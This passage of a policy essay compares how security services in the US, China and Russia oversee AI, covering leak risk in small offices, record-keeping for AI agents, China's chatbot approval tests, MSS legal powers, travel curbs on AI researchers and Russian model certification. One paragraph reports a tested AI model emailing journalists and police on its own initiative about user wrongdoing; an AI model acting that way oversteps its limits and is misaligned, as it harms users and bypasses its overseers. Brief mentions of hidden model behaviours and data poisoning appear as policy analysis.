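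Snowden's leak about phone records was probably justified by Sagar's standards. He had documents to prove it, named himself within days, and exposed a programme that an appeals court later found unlawful. His disclosures about spying on foreign governments are much harder to defend, because that is the NSA's job. The Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. He has said he would return for a trial if he could explain his reasons to the jury.

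### When few people know

The phone programme lasted for years and many people knew about it, so there was time for one of them to object, whereas the sabotage decision takes three weeks. Suppose each person who knows about the falsified estimate has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one person leaks it is then about 95 per cent in a group of 300, 26 per cent in a group of 30 and 5 per cent in a group of five. The real chance in a small group is probably lower, because investigators would have few suspects and the manager would have picked people he trusted.

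AI could reduce the number of insiders able to report wrongdoing. If software translates intercepts, counts chips and drafts the estimate, an office might need five analysts instead of thirty. A manager could tell the software to drop a paragraph from the estimate, and no analyst would see it. AI also makes leakers easier to catch, for example by spotting unusual access to files or matching a leaked text to its author.

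An AI system might report wrongdoing itself. Anthropic said in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed journalists and the police when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by users and told it to act boldly. An intelligence agency would have good reasons to remove this behaviour, since the model could be wrong and a foreign spy could feed it false evidence to make it publish real secrets.

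Congress has already set up one way to find problems without a leaker. Under the 2026 intelligence act, certain agencies must survey their analysts about objectivity, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* directs those agencies to send the findings to the committees. A survey can reveal problems in a large department, but in an office of five the manager could probably guess who had complained.

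Records are more promising, because software can save every instruction it receives and every draft it produces. The inspector general has a right to direct access to the agencies' records, and officials can't refuse him merely because the material is highly classified. He could find the manager's order to delete the paragraph without any analyst risking her career. The Senate bill would have the DNI issue guidance on AI agents, but the committee's summary doesn't mention a duty to keep the agents' records. Congress could add that duty and bar anyone in the office that wrote an estimate from erasing the records.

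## Security services and AI in China and Russia

In China and Russia, civilian bodies do most of the visible regulation of AI, while the security services control specific matters, such as who may travel and which models may be trained on government data. These services have far more power at home than the CIA or the NSA, but the public evidence does not show that they run AI. They may do more in secret. Neither country has a close equivalent to an American inspector general, who can demand an agency's drafts and report the findings to Congress, and journalists in either country would find it dangerous to report on secret activity.

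### China's civilian regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet, is the country's main AI regulator. It is civilian only in the sense that it isn't a police or spy service, since it is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. In December 2021 it and three other agencies began requiring companies to file their algorithms for review, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that this requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which must also undergo a security assessment.

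Rules issued in 2023 extended this system to chatbots and other generative AI. Before launch, a company tests its model against a technical standard published in 2024. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which concern "core socialist values". The model must acceptably answer at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The CAC's provincial office reviews the results, and the national office decides whether to accept the service. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services.

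China publishes the score a model must reach to pass its standard, whereas the NSA's hacking threshold is classified. Companies therefore know what score to aim for in China, although officials can also put their own questions to a model. The standard mostly measures whether a model is politically safe. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a company that skips the process may lose its service, and AI companions with a million registered users now need a separate security assessment.

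China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could train a model able to do most of the lab's AI research and use it internally for a year without filing anything. American policy has much the same gap.

China's planning ministry (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its industry ministry handle subsidies, data centres and standards. They are carrying out "AI Plus", a 2025 government plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the plan alongside Cowhig's translation of an article by the state security minister. Officials whose careers depend on the plan's success have a reason to resist security rules that slow it down.

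The CAC and six other bodies, including the police ministry, signed the 2023 rules, but the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, did not. The CAC also took the public lead when China suspected that Nvidia's H20 chips were insecure, and summoned the company, according to the state magazine Beijing Review.

### The Ministry of State Security's legal powers

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and protects the Communist Party's hold on power. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) finds that the MSS has become more prominent under Xi Jinping, apparently because its political influence has grown. Three laws give the MSS, or the state more broadly, power over AI companies.

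Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work in accordance with the law. American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese AI company must spy when asked. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued that Chinese law does not let officials order a company to build secret access into its equipment. Their reading may be correct, but no company is publicly known to have refused the Ministry of State Security and won in court, so a foreign customer can't rely on it.

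In 2023 China's legislature extended the Counter-Espionage Law, which had concentrated on state secrets and intelligence, to other documents and data "related to national security and interests". That phrase could include an AI company's training methods. American secrecy rules give the NSA no comparable power over a developer's research. The revised law also lets the Ministry of State Security (MSS) bar a citizen from leaving China if it thinks the trip might endanger national security.

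China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people who handle secrets to get approval before going abroad, and restricts them for a period after they change jobs. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A separate secrecy administration enforces the law, so the MSS is not the only body that could keep an engineer from leaving the country.

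China's rule on reporting software flaws may matter as much as these laws. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, that the MSS also receives these reports. If a Chinese model finds a flaw in a Chinese router, the manufacturer must report it, and the MSS may hear about it before customers have a fix. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered for software flaws raises a similar worry about the NSA, though American companies have no comparable general duty to report.

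The other arrangement concerns what the Chinese government may buy. Since December 2023, a testing centre that Western researchers regard as part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) has published lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it considers secure and reliable enough for official use. The lists are the clearest public case of an MSS body setting a threshold, but they cover only hardware and basic software. The centre is not publicly known to have published a similar list for frontier models.

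### Travel limits on researchers

The Decoder reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted its staff's travel, and that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government made the decision. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The officials feared leaks, American takeovers of valuable technology, and arrests that Washington could use as leverage.

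In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China's travel limits on AI workers had spread to other private companies, including Alibaba. Founders, researchers and executives whose work China considers strategically important now need "approval from relevant authorities" before travelling, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing had long held the passports of officials and state-company managers, but applying such controls to private AI companies was new. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* adds that the authorities list people for their strategic value, regardless of rank or employer.

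Most coverage of the reported travel limits repeats Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so a dozen articles amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Information Age notes that those sources did not say how widely the limits apply or to which jobs, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. The reports are consistent with Chinese law, which already lets the authorities stop citizens leaving or deny them passports on broadly worded security grounds (Human Rights Watch, 2025). They are also consistent with new foreign investment rules, in force since July 2026, which restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

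Nobody has publicly identified the "relevant authorities". The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that engineers hand their passports to their employers, who sometimes describe this as company policy and sometimes as government policy. An engineer whose employer holds her passport may therefore have no official decision to appeal. An American engineer could be in a similar position if the vetting partnerships under NSPM-11 led to a confidential recommendation against her, though she could still leave the country.

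### The spy chief's warnings

The MSS talks about AI in public more than most intelligence agencies do. In October 2024 it warned on its WeChat account that AI tools can leak sensitive data (Global Times, *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI*, 2024). In August 2025 it warned about false material in training data (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025), and in April 2026 it warned about people deliberately poisoning such data, as Trivium China noted.

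In June it warned about the grey market in "relay services", which give Chinese developers access to Claude and GPT models that Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially offer in mainland China. The dangers it named included leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) describes this as a sign that Beijing was widening its scrutiny from developers to the services that connect users to models.

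On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a much longer warning. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that he named six risks and put the threat to "political security" first. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking was becoming faster and more automated, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article, reports that he called for more party control of AI and stricter government supervision.

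Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează*, drawing on the Financial Times, calls this the ministry's first public statement on AI, but the earlier warnings show it wasn't. The article also notes that Chen did not warn that AI might cause human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, he describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

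Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Chen published the article in the CAC's journal, where he had previously written about cyber threats. If the minister could give AI companies orders himself, he might not need to argue for more supervision in another agency's journal. But Chinese leaders often publish such articles to announce positions the party has already settled in private.

Any dispute between the MSS and the CAC could go to the Central National Security Commission, a party body that Xi chairs. The party decided to create it in 2013, and at a meeting in May 2023 the commission called for better security governance of AI. It has the most authority to balance security against AI development, but it is among the hardest bodies to observe because it publishes neither its minutes nor a full list of members.

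This evidence suggests that the MSS polices foreign models entering China and people and secrets leaving it, while the CAC decides which chatbots the public may use. The MSS's controls can also affect research inside China, because a researcher who can't attend a conference abroad may do different work. No public record shows the MSS setting a capability threshold for a Chinese model or stopping a training run, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, since a company that received such an order could not safely talk about it.

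### The FSB and FSTEC in Russia

The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security service and the main successor to the KGB, certifies encryption. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a smaller regulator under the Defence Ministry, certifies most other products that protect information, such as firewalls. A developer submits its product to an approved laboratory, which may search the source code for undeclared functions.

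FSTEC also sets security rules for government computer systems. Its Order 117, in force since March 2026, includes rules for AI, among them a ban on passing restricted information from those systems to a model's developer. Companies that wanted to sell AI to a ministry therefore had to satisfy FSTEC before Russia had an AI law. But inspectors can't check a model's billions of numerical parameters for hidden functions the way they check a firewall's code, so they have to ask the model questions and watch what it does, as the CAC and the NSA do.

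In February 2026 Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the FSB director, Alexander Bortnikov, the defence minister, and the head of the state-controlled bank Sber, according to Meduza's *Искусственный интеллект в России будут развивать главы ФСБ и Минобороны* (2026). A deputy prime minister and a Kremlin official, both civilians, were named co-chairs and chaired its second meeting in July. An analyst quoted in Vedomosti's *Зачем Путин создал комиссию по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026) saw the presence of the FSB and the Defence Ministry as a sign that they want to use AI, and thought the commission might become a place where customers like these negotiate with Sber and the internet company Yandex.

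A draft Russian AI law in the spring would have required developers to get approval from the FSB and FSTEC before training models on government data, according to Kommersant's *Нейросети будут обучать на госданных после одобрения ФСБ* (2026). It would also have created a register of "trusted" models. An industry association feared new barriers, while one developer, MWS AI, expected little effect on training, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential council of civil law experts had criticised the original version.

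The government cut the bill heavily, and Putin signed it in July. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the final law covers only models with at least a billion parameters and drops the provisions on trusted models. It creates a "sovereign" category for models that a Russian company develops entirely itself and a "national" category for models that can include foreign components with open licences. Both can receive state support, and from March 2027 the government can reserve sensitive uses for them.

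The security services kept their role in the detailed rules. The timetable submitted with the bill called for the FSB and FSTEC to help the digital ministry draft the decree on which uses to reserve for Russian models, according to Interfax's *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только российских моделей ИИ* (2026). On 27 November the ministry published draft rules for awarding the two statuses, described in Interfax's *Разработаны правила развития ИИ в России* (2026) and Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*.

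1. The developer gives the Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a description of the model and its training, with unlimited access for putting questions to it.
2. The institute checks whether the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".
3. The digital ministry checks the paperwork and sends the application to the "security bodies" for their agreement.
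4. A government commission decides, and the ministry enters the approved model in a public register.

The ministry calls the institute an independent laboratory. It is independent of the developers, but it has worked with FSTEC for years, for example on the security of Linux. A developer can contest the institute's findings, but the published accounts don't name the security bodies or mention any way to contest their refusal. In Russian administration, a body can usually block a decision by withholding its agreement.

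If the rules take effect in this form, a model will formally need the security services' consent to receive the status. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA's consent in this way. But the status is optional, so a company that wants neither government support nor reserved government work can release a chatbot without it.

### What a weak industry changes

Russia has no frontier model for its security services to govern. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all the country's major AI systems build on foreign models. According to Kommersant's *Модель поведения* (2026), one analyst thought about 90 per cent of Russian AI companies could immediately be ruled out for national status.

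The draft requires the developer of a sovereign model to have computing clusters of at least 4 exaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. That is about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if the ministry means the numerical precision that companies commonly use for training. The imaginary 100-megawatt Chinese data centre could power about 70,000 of them.

Russia's weakness in AI gives the government a reason to be lenient, because strict rules might leave it with no approved models. The bill, as submitted in June, let organisations keep existing AI systems until September 2032 if they stored the data in Russia. The same weakness means the security bodies will probably have to approve national models built on Chinese ones. They can test such a model, but they can't see how the Chinese company trained it, and a hidden behaviour might survive a Russian company's adjustments.

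A state that can't win the AI race loses less than the leaders do if countries sabotage one another's projects. Russia's security services may therefore matter more to frontier AI as potential saboteurs of foreign projects than as regulators of Russian ones, though there is no public evidence that they have attacked a foreign project.

### Who could object

| Question | United States | China | Russia |
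|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The NSA director, for the hacking threshold | The CAC, for public chatbots. Unnamed authorities, for travel | A government commission, if unnamed security bodies agree |
| Whom did they have to tell? | The intelligence committees, about intelligence activities | Party superiors | The president and his staff |
| Who could check the judgment? | Cleared legislators, inspectors general and, within limits, judges | Party discipline officials and rival ministries | The president's staff and, within limits, prosecutors |
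| What followed if it was wrong? | Sometimes a hearing, a lawsuit or a reversal | Possibly punishment for the official, with little redress for the person harmed | Much the same as in China |

Bovens's definition of accountability allows the forum to be a superior, so a Chinese or Russian security chief has someone to answer to. The Chinese party's discipline inspectors can end any official's career, but Liu Yanping, who led their team inside the MSS, received a suspended death sentence for bribery in 2023. Martin notes that the MSS reports to the party's top political and legal body, whose head, Chen Wenqing, ran the MSS until 2022. These overseers are well placed to detect disloyalty or theft, but have less reason to ask whether the ministry was wrong to keep a particular engineer in the country.

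Rival ministries and companies sometimes win concessions from these agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's first draft of the 2023 generative AI rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. After businesses and academics objected, the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. In Russia, Sber's chief and a former head of Yandex sit on the AI commission, giving them access that smaller companies lack. In 2019, Yandex resisted an FSB demand for the keys to its email and storage services until officials announced a compromise.

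Neither country has courts that could reliably overrule a security service. China's Counter-Espionage Law lets people contest penalties before officials and then a judge, but does not clearly extend that right to travel bans. The judge also answers to the Communist Party. Russian prosecutors supervise the FSB but may not examine its sources and methods. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Russian demand for help decrypting messages on the app Telegram violated the right to privacy. Russia left the court's system in 2022 and does not carry out its rulings.

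Since 2022 Russian authorities have also jailed several physicists from a Novosibirsk institute that studies hypersonic flight, convicting them of treason in closed trials. Colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the physicists' foreign papers and talks for secrets and found none. An AI researcher in Moscow who reads that letter will probably conclude that official permission to publish offers little protection.

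Journalists and opposition politicians can do little to hold the security services to account. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) lists criticism of a Ministry of State Security article among China's most censored topics in April 2026. The article had blamed "foreign organizations" for young people's reluctance to overwork. No opposition party in either country has a right to see intelligence.

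Personal rule also distorts intelligence. Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin questioned his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, on television and scolded him when he hesitated over recognising two breakaway regions. If Putin asked how close an American company was to automating its research, Naryshkin would have to weigh the evidence against Putin's likely reaction. American analysts have some reason for the same caution, since Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after an unwelcome memo. But the memo became public, legislators protested, and neither official went to prison.

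The American system looks most like China's when officials act informally. The White House's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 and the Chinese authorities' hold on engineers' passports both worked without a published rule, and in both cases refusing looked risky. The systems differ in the public scrutiny and legal challenges that can follow. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, members of both parties demanded his evidence, and Anthropic won one of two court cases against the Pentagon while still doing business. None of these things is publicly known to have happened to a Chinese AI company in a dispute with the MSS.

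### How Chinese scholars read the American memorandum

Less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, six researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). They argue that the United States is regulating the industry lightly while giving security agencies earlier access to frontier models and more say over who gets them, rather than simply moving from deregulation to regulation. They conclude that companies no longer decide alone when to release a model, which would bring the agencies close to being de facto governors of frontier AI.

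NSPM-11 directs the secretary of state, in consultation with the DNI, to plan how to share the intelligence agencies' assessments of foreign AI with allies. The researchers expect Washington to use these assessments as a diplomatic tool, to label some countries' technology as risky and rally its partners. Eleven weeks later, the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. This fits the prediction, but the United States might equally have made the accusation because it was true.

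U.S. agencies also want different things. The Commerce Department worried about dangerous abilities leaking abroad, while the NSA reportedly kept using a preview of Mythos because it is good at finding software flaws. The research suggests that the memorandum's waivers exist partly to accommodate such needs, which is a reasonable inference.

The researchers are most critical of the memorandum's secrecy and its self-imposed limits. They write that because the annex is classified, outsiders will struggle to judge how the rules on autonomous weapons and human oversight change. The memorandum also does not specify whether Congress, the courts or the executive has the authority to draw its "red lines", so they call those lines "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". American critics have made similar complaints, and the researchers draw partly on one of them, Michael Horowitz.

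The article does not cover who sets the red lines in China, and scholars at a Chinese state university could hardly publish a frank account. Its 33 references include White House texts, American court reporting and analysis by former American officials. An American scholar writing the same article about the MSS would have the published laws, Chen's essay and a few anonymously sourced reports, and would have to guess most of what the Fudan researchers could look up.
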